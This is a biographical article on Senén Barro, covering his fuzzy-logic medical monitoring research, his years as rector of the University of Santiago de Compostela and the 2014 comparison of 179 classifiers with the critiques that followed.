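# Senén Barro: artificial intelligence researcher, rector of the University of Santiago de Compostela and director of CiTIUS

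## From physics to fuzzy logic and a research group, 1985–2002

Senén Barro Ameneiro (born in 1962 in As Pontes, Galicia) is a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence at the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela (USC), a public university in north-western Spain. He studied there and has spent his career there. He was its rector, or elected head, from 2002 to 2010, and since 2019 he has directed CiTIUS, its research centre for intelligent technologies. His name appears on papers about machine learning and fuzzy logic, and in Spanish public debate about AI.

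### Physics, electronics and two teachers

Barro graduated in physics from the USC in 1985. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of July 2025, he began teaching there in January 1986 and received his doctorate in 1988.

The field of that doctorate differs between his CVs. In 2025 Barro wrote "Computer Science", whereas CiTIUS's *Scientific Director* (2019), a shorter CV from the year he took over the centre, has "Physics". Either label would suit the work, because some computing research at the USC in the 1980s took place in the Faculty of Physics. For example, another doctoral candidate defended *Un sistema electrónico-informático para la obtención y tratamiento digital de potenciales evocados* (1990) there in 1986, in the Department of Electronics, on equipment and software for recording the brain's electrical responses to stimuli. The 2025 CV also misstates the levels of his qualifications,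 putting the first degree at level 8 of the European Qualifications Framework, which is the doctoral level, and the doctorate at level 7. This evidence slightly favours "Physics", but only the university's record of the thesis could settle it.

In his acceptance speech for a 2020 national computing prize, *Discurso de agradecimiento en la ceremonia de entrega de los Premios* (Barro Ameneiro, 2021), Barro credits José Mira and Ramón Ruiz with starting his scientific life. Mira (1944–2008), also a physicist, had written a thesis in Madrid on cybernetic models of learning. His supervisor was José García Santesmases, whom Barro ranks first among the pioneers of Spanish computing. In 1981 Mira moved from Granada to Santiago to take the chair of electronics, and almost all of his Granada team followed within a couple of years. He worked on the border between neuroscience and computing, and he built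 knowledge-based systems, programs that hold an expert's knowledge in explicit form, for industry and medicine. Barro's later research has traces of both interests.

In the speech, Barro describes Ruiz more as a person than as a scientist, recalling someone capable of hours of intelligent, unhurried conversation, with laughter. Barro did not say who supervised his own thesis, but the dates show that he finished both his degree and his doctorate during Mira's years at Santiago.

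Mira had left for UNED, Spain's national distance university, by 1989. In 1990 Barro founded the Intelligent Systems Group at the USC, which he led until 2019. According to CiTIUS, he became an associate professor the same year the group was founded. He headed the Department of Electronics and Computer Science from 1993 to 2002, and in June 1995, at 32, he became a full professor, the highest rank in Spanish university teaching. In the 2021 speech he called the group his best scientific project and named two of its members, Alberto Bugarín and Paulo Félix, to represent all the others.

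### The intensive-care system of 1988

Barro's doctoral research was on patient monitoring, the continuous tracking of a patient's condition. *Telemonitorización de pacientes*, a chapter he wrote with Presedo, Vila and other members of his group around the end of the 1990s, divides monitoring into three steps that repeat for as long as it lasts. Sensors and laboratory tests supply data, computers process the data, and somebody evaluates the result and chooses a treatment. The physician usually does only the last step.

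The same chapter gives a short history of the field. In the postoperative recovery rooms of the 1930s, staff watched patients by eye, aided by a thermometer or a stethoscope. The first coronary care units opened in the United States and Canada in 1962, with electronic equipment to record the electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors still measured the traces on paper and searched them for odd shapes. A few researchers tried to process the ECG by computer in the 1960s, but computers became common in hospitals only after the microprocessor arrived in 1971. Artificial intelligence had an obvious use here, because it could automate part of the physician's judgement, such as deciding whether a rhythm was dangerous.

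The Fundación BBVA (2020), in its booklet on that year's computing prizes, credits Barro's thesis with the first intensive-care monitoring system to use artificial intelligence. The booklet does not specify which signals the system took in or what it inferred from them. The publication list for the University of Santiago de Compostela's *Grupo de Sistemas Intelixentes* includes several titles from the same period, 1988 to 1990, on ventricular arrhythmias, rhythm disturbances that arise in the heart's lower chambers and can kill within minutes. One from 1990 concerns "arrythmia monitoring using fuzzy reasoning". Judging by this related work, the thesis system probably took in the ECG and inferred whether the patient's heart rhythm was dangerous.

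A 1989 article on the list, in the *Journal of Biomedical Engineering*, presents a diagnostic system for life-threatening ventricular arrhythmias "and imitative artefacts" that works in the frequency domain. Programs of this kind split a few seconds of ECG into its component frequencies. A normal heartbeat has sharp spikes, which spread its energy over many frequencies. In ventricular fibrillation, when the muscle only quivers, the trace becomes a rough wave with most of its energy in a narrow band. A series of tests on how the energy is distributed can then separate one rhythm from another. An artefact is a disturbance from outside the heart, such as a loose electrode or a patient's movement, and one that imitates fibrillation will set off a false alarm unless the program distinguishes the two.

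It was not the first such system in the world. Lawrence Fagan and colleagues at Stanford University had built the Ventilator Manager (VM) by about 1980, some eight years before Barro's thesis. VM, which was artificial intelligence by the standards of the day, took measurements from the automatic monitoring equipment of an intensive care unit, interpreted them with explicit rules, and suggested changes in the treatment of patients on breathing machines. Its rules also allowed for time, since a reading that is normal at one stage of treatment may be alarming at another.

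Narrower versions of the claim may still be true. The system could have been the first in Spain, or the first to apply a particular technique to dangerous heart rhythms. The Fundación BBVA made neither of these claims, and its text, written to honour the winners, gave no evidence for the broader one. Perhaps tellingly, the historical outline by Presedo and colleagues, including Barro, does not list the 1988 system as a milestone.

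### Fuzzy logic

The word "fuzzy", which describes much of Barro's research in the following decade, already appears in the titles of 1989 and 1990. In classical logic, a statement is either true or false. This works well for "the patient is over 65" but badly for much of what patients tell their doctors. Barro's example, in the prize booklet, is a patient who noticed certain symptoms "shortly after the test". People make decisions with such phrases all the time, but a computer needs a rule for them. A cut-off at 20 minutes would be a crude rule, because a symptom at 19 minutes would count in full and one at 21 minutes would not count at all.

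Fuzzy logic, which grew out of a 1965 paper by Lotfi Zadeh of the University of California, Berkeley, removes the jump by letting a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A membership function links a vague term to measurable values. It assigns each possible value *x* a number μ(*x*) between 0 and 1, the degree to which *x* fits the term. If the function takes only the values 0 and 1, the result is an ordinary yes-or-no category.

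As an illustration, suppose that "shortly after the test" is fully true up to 10 minutes and then falls in a straight line to 0 at 30 minutes. With *t* for the minutes since the test, the membership function is:

- μ(*t*) = 1, for *t* from 0 to 10
- μ(*t*) = (30 − *t*)/20, for *t* between 10 and 30
- μ(*t*) = 0, for *t* of 30 or more

A symptom at 18 minutes then fits the phrase to degree (30 − 18)/20 = 0.6. If the patient's pain is also "intense" to degree 0.8, then "intense pain shortly after the test" holds to degree min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, because the usual rule for "and" takes the smaller degree. The usual rule for "or" takes the larger degree, and the rule for "not" subtracts the degree from 1.

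The 0.6 is the degree to which 18 minutes fits the word "shortly". It is not a probability, because the clinician in this example knows exactly when the symptom came. A probability would measure, for instance, how often patients with this symptom turn out to have had a reaction to the test.

Under the minimum rule only the weakest condition counts, so if the pain rose from 0.8 to 1, the combined degree would stay at 0.6, which a user may not want. Some fuzzy systems multiply the degrees instead, and the result here would rise from 0.48 to 0.6. The minimum rule also breaks the law of classical logic that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. "Shortly after the test and not shortly after the test" comes out true to degree min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4 instead of 0. Defenders of fuzzy logic can reply that this is roughly how people talk about borderline cases ("it was and it wasn't"). A more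 practical objection is that somebody has to choose the numbers 10 and 30, and the conclusions can be no better than that choice. In medicine this is partly an advantage, because a doctor can look at the curve for "shortly" and correct it, which is much harder with a statistical model whose parameters have no names.

### Fuzzy time, chains of rules and heart monitors

Some of the group's most characteristic work dealt with time. A monitoring system has to reason about when things happened and how long they lasted, often from vague reports such as "shortly after". Barro, Marín, Mira and Patón took up this problem in *A model and a language for the fuzzy representation and handling of time* (1994). In models of this type, a date or duration can be a range of values, each with its own degree of possibility, and the program calculates with the whole range.

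In the earlier illustration, suppose that nobody wrote down the exact time of the test. Noon is fully possible, and the possibility falls in a straight line to 0 at 11:55 and 12:05. The symptom came "shortly after". To find when it can have occurred, the program adds the fuzzy test time and the fuzzy delay, which for straight-line shapes means adding their corners. Any time from 12:00 to 12:10 is then fully possible, and the possibility falls to 0 at 12:35, the sum of the latest test time and the longest delay. If a nurse recorded a fall in blood pressure at 12:20, the program can calculate how compatible that time is with the patient's account. The answer is again 0.6, because 12:20 is 15 minutes before the end of a 25-minute slope.

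The group later extended the approach from single moments to patterns of change over time. The University of Santiago de Compostela's *Grupo de Sistemas Inteligentes* lists two 1999 articles on "fuzzy temporal profiles", one on expressing them in words and one on using them to detect trends. A profile describes how a measurement changes, with fuzzy limits on the size and duration of each change, much as clinicians describe the course of an illness. For example, it might describe a moderate rise over a few minutes and then a slow fall.

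A medical program also needs many rules, some of which use the conclusions of others. In *Fuzzy reasoning supported by Petri nets* (1994), Bugarín and Barro used a type of diagram that computer scientists use for processes with several steps. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which fire when the places before them hold the tokens they need and then put tokens into the places after them. For a set of rules, each place can stand for a statement and each transition for a rule. In a simplified example with two invented rules, the first concludes "suspect a reaction" from "intense pain" and "shortly after the test", and the second concludes "call the doctor" from "suspect a reaction" and "low blood pressure". With the degrees above, the first transition passes on 0.6. If the blood pressure is "low" to degree 0.5, the second passes on min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5. Because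 the net lays out the connections between rules in advance, the program does not have to search the whole collection for the next rule to apply. By 1999 members of the group had combined the two lines of work in an article that projects temporal rules onto fuzzy Petri nets.

Barro and his collaborators applied these methods to myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle. *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Senén Barro*, a list from the Polytechnic University of Cartagena (UPCT), includes a proposal for the fuzzy evaluation of ischaemic episodes (1995), a fuzzy model of the expert's knowledge for detecting ischaemia from the ECG (1996), and SUTIL, an "intelligent ischemia monitoring system" (1997). Ischaemia shifts part of the ECG trace away from its normal level. Fuzzy logic suits this problem well because a cardiologist judges how large the shift is and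 how long it lasts, and there is no exact threshold for "large" or "long".

Presedo and colleagues describe the next version, Sutil+, while it was still experimental. They saw a paradox in the coronary units of the time, where more and better data on a patient were always welcome but could exceed what the staff could absorb. They therefore argued for a system that gave doctors fewer and more meaningful statements. Sutil+ had no sensors of its own. It collected data over the unit's local network from the commercial bedside monitors already in use, so the group didn't have to acquire the signals itself and the unit's routine was undisturbed. However, this made the system dependent on each manufacturer's data format, and at that stage it could communicate only with monitors from one company, Marquette. It ran on an ordinary PC with 64 megabytes of memory. A central web server stored the results,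 which doctors could consult through a browser from outside the unit.

The chapter then discusses remote monitoring, which had a local motive because Galicia's population is widely scattered. A family doctor could send readings to a hospital specialist by modem. An ambulance could transmit an ECG over the mobile telephone network at 9,600 baud, which was fast enough for the heart trace but not for live images. Patients with mild conditions could stay at home with sensors linked by radio. Most systems for monitoring heart patients remotely were still experimental, which the authors attributed partly to distrust among public health managers and partly to a lack of doctors committed to the new technology.

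Barro also helped to organise the field. The University of Santiago de Compostela's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Alejandro Sobrino Cerdeiriña* lists two books on fuzzy logic by Barro and Sobrino: a volume of studies and applications (1993) and a selection of papers by Spanish authors with comments (1998). In 1996 he chaired the organising committee of the IEEE International Symposium on Multiple-Valued Logic, the family of logics that includes fuzzy logic. He and Marín, his co-author on fuzzy time, edited *Fuzzy Logic in Medicine*, which Springer published in 2002. He remained interested in vague language after 2002, and his group later built a system that turned weather data into sentences.

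### Neural networks, neurons and potatoes

Alongside its work on fuzzy logic, the group built neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than following rules written by an expert, and applied them to heart signals. Publication lists at the University of Santiago de Compostela include a network for recognising patterns in several channels at once, as in an ECG, where electrodes record the heart from different angles. They also include a system using self-organizing maps, networks that group similar inputs without needing labels, and a 1998 mathematical model for classifying T waves, the part of the trace that shows the heart muscle recovering after each beat. Neural networks can learn patterns that nobody has put into words, but their results are hard to explain, whereas fuzzy rules are readable to an expert, who must first be able to state them.

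Barro also studied the brain, Mira's old subject. He worked with the University of Santiago de Compostela's *Departamento de Fisioloxía* to publish computer models of the cuneate nucleus, a relay in the brainstem for touch signals from the upper body. A 2001 model reproduced the nucleus's local circuitry, and a 2002 paper dealt with how the nucleus might detect edges and distinguish between movements. The collaboration continued until at least 2006.

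Barro also worked with the University of Santiago de Compostela's *Analytical Chemistry-Lugo* group. In two 2001 papers in the journal *Analyst*, he and the group's chemists tried to characterise and authenticate potatoes sold under a Galician quality label. One paper used the potatoes' metal content as evidence and compared classical pattern-recognition techniques with a new procedure based on vector quantization, which represents a large set of data by a small number of typical examples.

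## Rector of the university and president of RedEmprendia, 2002–2017

In June 2002, at 39, Barro stepped down as head of his department to become rector of the University of Santiago de Compostela. He succeeded Darío Villanueva, a literary scholar who later directed the Real Academia Española, and served two terms, until June 2010.

### How Spanish universities chose a rector

The rules for choosing a rector had changed six months earlier. Under a law of 1983, staff and students elected a university assembly, the *claustro*, whose members then chose the rector. The universities law of December 2001 gave staff and students a direct vote. Trinidad Requena, Alemán Bracho and García Moreno (2015), in *Comportamiento electoral en las elecciones a rector en las universidades españolas (2002-2015)*, see this as a shift towards a presidential type of rector. The new law also let the rector name 30%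 of the Governing Council, the main decision-making body, and reduced the assembly's power to remove a rector. The rector represents the university, manages it and carries out the decisions of its governing bodies.

Votes were weighted by group. The law reserved at least 51% of the total weight for professors with both a doctorate and a permanent civil service post, and each university divided the rest among its other teachers, students and administrative staff. Suppose a university gave these four groups 51%, 10%, 27% and 12%. A candidate who won 60% of the professors, half of the other teachers, 40% of the students and half of the administrative staff would score 30.6 + 5 + 10.8 + 6 = 52.4%, and would win despite clearly losing among students. If nobody won a majority, the top two candidates went to a second round.

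Each voting group kept its full weight regardless of its turnout. Trinidad Requena and colleagues calculated that turnout in Galician rector elections between 2002 and 2015 averaged 88.4% among professors with doctorates and 76.2% among administrative staff, but only 15.4% among students.

In 2006 the CRUE, the national conference of rectors, judged that direct election would not improve the government of universities. Barro sat on its steering committee at the time, but this does not establish what he thought. Trinidad Requena and colleagues are more favourable, and argue that a direct vote gives the rector the legitimacy to push through changes. Their best evidence is that after a reform published in April 2007 let each university choose its own method (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2007), only Seville, as far as they knew, went back to election by the assembly. This is good evidence that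 people accepted direct election, but weaker evidence that it produced better-run universities.

### Two terms and a successor

Barro was probably among the first rectors elected by direct vote, because he took office so soon after the law. By 14 October 2002 he was signing official notices, such as one in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2002) that named the committees for new professorships, including one in particle physics.

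He won again in 2006. One of his opponents was almost certainly Juan Casares Long, a professor of chemical engineering and former director of Galicia's supercomputing centre, since according to press reports in 2010 Casares was then standing for the second time in a row. *Un Catedrático de Ingeniería Química rector de la Universidad de Santiago* (2010), a blog post that repeats those reports, also gives the result of the election to succeed Barro. Casares led a field of seven in the first round on 5 May 2010 and beat Lourenzo Fernández Prieto in the second by 56.91% to 43.09%. These figures are weak evidence of what voters thought of Barro's eight years as rector, since he was not a finalist.

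Barro's rectorship ended in June 2010, as the work history in his 2025 CV states, although the summary in the same document gives "2002-2012". Xunta de Galicia's *A Consellería de Educación nomea a Juan José Casares Long novo reitor* records the vote of 26 May, and Barro's signature as rector still appears in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 11 de junio de 2010* (2010), which appointed six lecturers.

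### Research, new companies and ties abroad

Barro says that as rector he promoted internationalisation, research and entrepreneurship. An official biography, CiTIUS's *Senén Barro Ameneiro*, credits him with promoting the university's "research, innovative and entrepreneurial profile". The Madrid think tank Real Instituto Elcano uses the same phrase in its profile, *Senén Barro*, so it was probably repeating the biography rather than making its own judgement. Most of the detail comes from the university's news service, which reported openings and plans more often than their results.

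The Universidade de Santiago de Compostela opened a biology research centre of nearly 6,000 square metres. It also ran a programme of summer research stays that only one other Spanish university, the Autónoma de Madrid, hosted. For the academic year 2006–2007, its social council, the body that represents outside interests in a Spanish public university, approved the distribution of 114 grants. These grants introduced final-year students to research through part-time work in a department (Universidade de Santiago de Compostela, 2022). Barro joined the mayor of Lugo and the president of the provincial council to present Campus de Lugo 2015, a set of plans for the university's second campus, 100 kilometres away in Lugo.

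Barro inherited part of the university's support for new companies. In 2009, the Universidade de Santiago de Compostela held the tenth edition of its contest for innovative business ideas and received a record number of proposals. If the contest was annual, it began around 2000, before Barro took office, so he can take credit for its growth but not its creation. The social council's decisions of 2006 also mention a capital increase at Unixest, the company that manages the university's business interests.

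Barro's international work as rector focused on Latin America and, towards the end, on China. He took part in a seminar in Barcelona where a report on higher education in Latin America, Spain and Portugal was presented. The report was by CINDA, a group of Latin American and European universities. The University of Santiago agreed to host a forum of Chinese and Spanish universities in 2010, and the Chinese ambassador, Zhu Bangzao, visited the Santiago campus.

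According to one headline, the University of Santiago de Compostela carried out 80% of the actions in its information technology plan for 2004–2006. The figure came from the university's own report to its Governing Council, and it does not show whether the important actions were among those completed.

### Campus Vida

Barro and his biographers mention Campus Vida ("Life Campus") more often than any of his other achievements. It was a plan to build up the main Santiago campus around the life sciences, and in 2009 it won the title of Campus of International Excellence in a new national competition.

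The government wanted a number of Spanish universities to be among the best in Europe by 2015. *Orden PRE/1996/2009, de 20 de julio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2009), published in July, set the rules for a two-phase competition. On 1 October, the first phase awarded €53 million to 28 projects (Universidad de Oviedo, 2009). A shortlist then went before a panel of international experts, with €150 million in loans available for the winners. Barro went to Madrid to present Santiago's proposal to the panel.

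The result came on 26 November, four months after the rules. According to IMDEA Networks' *University Carlos III of Madrid qualifies as International Campus of Excellence* (2009), 18 projects received funding, and nine of those also received the International Campus of Excellence title. Barro's CV gives the number of titles awarded as eight, which is probably a slip. The nine winning projects shared more than €103 million, an average of about €11.5 million. Santiago's share was €7.5 million, about two-thirds of that average. Andalusia's regional government recorded the same sum for a project led by Córdoba, and €4 million each for Granada and Seville.

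The €7.5 million for Campus Vida was a loan, as the regional government made clear in Xunta de Galicia's *O Consello da xunta autoriza a sinatura dun convenio de colaboración*. The ministry lent money to the regions, which passed it on to their universities as aid. This gave Santiago an extra €7.5 million to spend, but the Galician public sector had to repay it. A Universidade de Santiago de Compostela headline at the time presented the money as an award and quoted Barro as saying that Campus Vida marked "a before and an after" for Galicia and its universities.

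The title is better outside evidence than most of the record because Santiago won it in a competition with international reviewers, ahead of larger universities such as Granada and Seville. However, it shows only that the reviewers were convinced in 2009 by a plan the university still had to carry out.

### The singular research centres

The part of the plan that lasted longest was probably a new type of research centre. In an ordinary Spanish department, a professor with a permanent post keeps it whether or not the research goes well. The university's "singular" centres added a second, conditional kind of membership. Their researchers still teach and hold university posts, but belong to the centre only while they meet its standards. CiTIUS's *Memoria de actividades 2019-2021*, an activity report, sets out four requirements:

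- An external scientific committee selects the researchers in open competition.
- The same committee keeps assessing their work, and the results decide whether they stay.
- The centre plans its science around measurable goals.
- An executive scientific director coordinates the researchers to meet those goals.

At CiTIUS, which the university set up under this model in 2010, the committee reviews the centre's activity and accounts every year. At least every four years it assesses each researcher on productivity, scientific quality and fit with the centre's plan. A general review, also every four years, can cover the use of space, the choice of research topics and whether the centre should continue. At the end of 2021 the committee had six members from institutions in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, none of them from Santiago.

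The model gives less influence to the colleagues who would otherwise decide on a researcher's admission, which matters in a system where departments have often been accused of favouring their own candidates. But the committee only advises. The centre's governing board, which the rector chairs, and the university's Governing Council receive its findings and make the final decisions. A rector could still protect a weak group, but would have to overrule a written assessment from outside.

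CiTIUS describes the model as pioneering in Galicia, though it is describing its own origins. The regional government, the Xunta, later gave the claim some support. By 2021 it recognised seven university research centres in Galicia, and four of them were singular centres in Santiago: CiTIUS and the centres for chemistry, molecular medicine and high-energy physics. Barro approved the model as rector and has worked under it as a scientific director since 2019.

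### What his successors had to pay for

Like Campus Vida, another university project relied on borrowed money. On 2 July 2009 the university signed an agreement with the Spanish state that covered the project's whole eligible cost with an advance on European regional development funds and a ten-year loan of €1.5 million. According to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2014), the university paid the first four instalments of €150,000, for 2010 to 2013, which left €900,000 to repay. The project was running late, and the ministry extended its deadline to 30 June 2014. Neither the loan nor the delay is large enough to show that Barro managed the university's money badly, but his successors had to repay most of the loan.

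The university did get into serious budget trouble afterwards. When Juan Viaño won the rectorship in April 2014, he told La Voz de Galicia (2014) that it had gone three years without a budget and that he wanted to rescue it. Those three years fell within Casares's term, during deep cuts to Spanish public spending, so Viaño's remark is weak evidence of the state of the finances in June 2010.

### In the rectors' conference

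The CRUE represents Spain's universities in dealings with the government and coordinates their shared work. Barro led its working group on information and communication technology (ICT) from June 2003 to October 2005, and was one of its vice-presidents from May 2008 until he left the rectorship. He also joined its steering committee, in either May 2003 or May 2005; his 2025 CV gives both dates. The earlier one fits better with his becoming head of the ICT group that June.

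Barro, a computer scientist as well as a rector, stayed involved in ICT after leaving the working group. In 2009 he chaired the organising committee of the conference of EUNIS, a European association for university information systems. Universidade de Santiago de Compostela's *Publications by the researcher in collaboration with Senen Barro Ameneiro* lists him as a co-author of *UniversiTIC 2010*, a CRUE report on how ICT in Spanish universities had developed since 2006.

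### RedEmprendia

Four months after leaving the rectorship, Barro became president of RedEmprendia, a network of 28 universities in Latin America, Spain and Portugal, and he stayed until June 2017. The network promoted technology transfer, in which research results reach companies through licences, contracts or new firms, and encouraged students and researchers to start businesses. His 2019 CV on the CiTIUS website gives his post as "President and Managing Director", so he seems to have run the network as well as chaired it.

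Sources differ on when he started. Fundación Bankinter's short profile, *Senén Barro*, gives 2008, whereas his CVs and the Elcano profile give 2010. The work history in his 2025 CV has the most precise date, October 2010, which is probably correct. Fundación Bankinter may have confused the post with the CRUE vice-presidency, which began in 2008.

Banco Santander and Universia, a university network that the bank sponsors, are RedEmprendia's only members besides the universities, according to a Fundación Bankinter profile. This suggests that Santander paid for a good part of the work, although the profile does not give a budget. From October 2015 to March 2018, Barro was principal investigator of a related project, Spin-off Lean Acceleration, which received €924,892 from the European Union's Erasmus+ programme. "Lean" methods test a business idea cheaply on possible customers before the founders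 invest much in it.

It is hard to tell how much RedEmprendia achieved, because the profiles and Barro's CVs describe its aims and the quality of its members but give no number of companies founded, licences sold or jobs created. Even a long list of companies would not by itself show the network's effect, since universities of this size produce some new firms every year without belonging to a network. A fair test would compare the members' results before and after they joined, or with those of similar universities outside the network.

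## Research, companies and honours after the rectorship

Barro still led the Intelligent Systems Group during his years at RedEmprendia. In 2014 he and three colleagues published a comparison of 179 classification methods in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It is the only one of the ten papers he selected for his 2025 CV that he marks as highly cited.

### A contest between 179 classifiers

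A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into classes. In a standard exercise, the program is given four measurements and the species of each iris in a collection, and then has to name the species of other irises from their measurements. Its accuracy is the share it names correctly.

In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) compared 179 classifiers from 17 families, including classical statistics, neural networks and decision trees. Researchers who propose a new classifier usually compare it only with closely related ones, on a few data sets. Most of the data in this study came from the UCI repository, the collection most used in the field. The researchers dropped 57 of its 165 classification sets, 25 of them because they were too large for the programs,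 and added four of their own on fish egg cells. Some sets pose more than one problem, so the total came to 121. The smallest had 10 cases and the largest 130,064.

Most of the tests had two stages. Many classifiers have settings that the user must choose, so the researchers first split each data set randomly in half, trained the classifier on one half and kept the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the other. They then ran a four-fold cross-validation on the whole data set, dividing it into four parts, training on three and testing on the fourth, and repeating until each part had served as the test. Of the 21,659 pairings of a classifier with a data set, 449 (2.1%) ended in an error.

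The authors compared the classifiers by average accuracy and by average rank, after ranking all 179 on each data set. They also measured each classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the maximum achieved on the data set. For example, a classifier that is right 72% of the time where the best one reaches 80% scores 90%.

A random forest came first. This method, which dates from 2001, grows many decision trees, each from a random sample of the examples and with a random choice of measurements at every fork, and then combines their predictions by vote. The best version had an average rank of 32.9 and an average accuracy of 82.0%. It achieved 94.1% of the maximum accuracy on average, and more than 90% of it on 102 of the 121 data sets. A support vector machine (SVM) came second in the paper's summary, with 92.3% of the maximum. This method finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between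 classes. The difference in accuracy between the two was not statistically significant.

The winner did well across the data sets but had the highest accuracy on only 12 of them, fewer than the kernel extreme learning machine, a type of neural network, which led on 16. The researchers also entered two methods of their own. One finished 23rd and the other far down the list, so it is unlikely that they designed the comparison to favour their own work.

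They concluded that most of the other families "are not competitive at all". In his CV on the CiTIUS website, *Curriculum Vitae Senén BARRO AMENEIRO*, Barro goes further, writing that the paper demonstrates "an overabundance of low-value solutions" that has produced thousands of papers and wastes public time and resources. The results support the narrower claim that someone who wants one reliable method for a small data set can ignore most of the 179. But the study ranked methods by accuracy, and a less accurate method may still be worth having because it is fast or easy to interpret. Even on accuracy, one form of discriminant analysis, a family judged uncompetitive, matched or beat every rival on five data sets.

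### The critique of 2016

Two years later, three researchers in Toronto, Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, replied in the same journal with *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (2016). They objected first to how the study had used its test data. The cases used to choose a classifier's settings made up half of the test cases in the second stage. This is like letting students see half of the exam questions while they revise, and it makes any method with settings to choose look better than it is. Barro and his co-authors had argued that there was no bias because the two stages used different sets, but the sets overlapped.

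The cross-validation was also done incorrectly. The four test sets should have had no cases in common, but in the smallest data set, which had 10 cases, two were tested three times each and six were never tested.

Another problem was that each classifier's average left out the data sets on which it had failed, so the averages covered slightly different data sets. Wainberg and colleagues took the eight classifiers with the highest average accuracy and recalculated their scores on only the data sets that all eight had completed. The table shows the first five.

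| Classifier | Average accuracy, 2014 | Corrected, 2016 | Failed data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel extreme learning machine | 81.96% | 81.84% | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned | 82.30% | 81.78% | 1 |
| Random forest, untuned | 81.93% | 81.58% | 1 |
| Random forest, parallel version (the 2014 winner) | 81.96% | 81.32% | 0 |
| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 81.81% | 81.30% | 2 |

The neural network moves into first place, but the gaps are too small to be meaningful. The critics also pointed out that the three random forests are one program with different settings, so their success shouldn't count three times.

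They also found an arithmetic error. To show that the winner was better than the SVM, the 2014 paper added up its margins of victory (193.8 percentage points) and of defeat (139.8), but those sums belonged to another version of the random forest. The correct sums are 220.4 and 219.6, which leaves an average advantage of 0.007 points over the 119 data sets that both methods completed.

The critique refutes the claim that random forests are "clearly the best family", but not the finding that they are among the best. Wainberg and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with separate tuning data, so readers cannot tell from their paper how much the overlap inflated the scores. However, the untuned random forest gained nothing from the overlap, because it had no settings to choose, and it still finished within 0.3 points of the top.

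### What newer comparisons find

Later comparisons have ranked random forests lower. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 data sets hand-picked from 1,053. They wanted realistic problems with at least 500 training cases, a minimum that nearly half of the 2014 data sets would miss. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger side should win ten times for every loss. A random forest with standard settings is fixed at 1,000 points. Tuning it and combining several versions raises its rating to 1,201. The leader, a neural network called RealMLP, is rated 1,569 and should beat that improved random forest about 89% of the time.

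It needs far more computing to do so. The standard random forest trains in less than half a second per 1,000 rows, whereas RealMLP, with all its tuning, takes almost two hours.

By September 2026 the lead had passed to foundation models for tables. These are large neural networks trained in advance, often on artificial tables. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new cases together, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research model that scores 1,769 on TabArena's 38 classification sets and should beat a standard random forest about 99 times in 100. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's newest model ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena as a whole. However, carefully tuned neural networks still do better on very large tables, and on tables where the new cases come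 from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as another hospital.

The 2014 ranking is therefore out of date, but its warning that no classifier is best on every data set still holds. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,030 data sets and compared three kinds of model on the 1,815 that all of them could handle. Boosted trees, which correct one another's errors in sequence, came first on 31.6% of these, ordinary neural networks on 33.9%, and an older foundation model on 34.5%. The study did not test random forests.

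Barro and his co-authors had also proposed the random forest as a "gold-standard" against which to measure new methods. TabArena does use it as a reference, though Erickson and colleagues chose it because it is fast and only moderately strong. TabArena's results also count against Barro's complaint about redundant methods, because a combination of all the models outperformed each individual model, and the models that contributed most to it were not always the highest ranked.

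### Faster classifiers and federated learning

Barro's group kept developing classifiers after 2014. The University of Santiago de Compostela's *Publicaciones de SENEN BARRO AMENEIRO* includes a fast SVM for large-scale problems (2022), a "quick" extreme learning machine (2022), and a formula for setting one of the SVM's parameters directly instead of by trial and error (2024). This work is slightly at odds with his remark about low-value solutions, but it deals with speed and size, and the earlier comparison had left out 25 data sets because of their size.

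From 2021 Barro also published on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while the data stay on each device. Usually, a server sends the current model to users' phones, each phone improves it with its own data and returns only the changes, and the server merges them into a new version. The titles of the group's papers point to two difficulties. First, users differ, so a model that suits the average may suit few of them; the title of a 2022 review in *Information Fusion* calls the problem "a long road ahead". Second, patterns in the data change over time, for example when people change their habits, and the system has to notice and adapt without losing what it learned before. A 2023 article in *Machine Learning* addresses this kind of continual learning with ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Barro wrote these papers with Fernando Casado, Roberto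 Iglesias and others, and some concern robots as well as phones.

### Weather forecasts in words

GALiWeather turns exact numbers into vague but readable sentences, the reverse of the group's earlier work on vague phrases. Barro developed the program with Alberto Bugarín, Alejandro Ramos Soto and Félix Díaz Hermida. The university registered it in June 2014 and licensed it to MeteoGalicia, the regional weather service.

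A simplified example shows the steps such a program needs. Suppose the forecast for one town is 2 mm of rain on Monday, 18 mm on Tuesday and 25 mm on Wednesday.

1. The program reads the figures for that town from the numerical forecast.
2. It converts them into degrees of a vague term, using a membership function. If "heavy" starts at 10 mm and is fully true from 20 mm, the three days are heavy to degrees 0, 0.8 and 1.
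3. It looks for a short statement that fits the series. "Heavy rain on all three days" has degree 0, because of Monday, whereas "heavy rain on Tuesday and Wednesday" has degree min(0.8, 1) = 0.8.
4. It puts the chosen statement into a grammatical sentence, such as "It will rain heavily from Tuesday".

The third step is the hardest to get right, because the program has to leave out most of the numbers to make the forecast readable but keep the one that matters to the reader.

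Fundación BBVA reported that by 2020 MeteoGalicia was offering a daily text for each of Galicia's 313 municipalities, with phrases such as "In the coming days the sky will be very cloudy". That is about 114,000 texts a year, far more than a team of forecasters could write by hand. MeteoGalicia's regular use of the program suggests that its meteorologists considered the texts good enough for the public.

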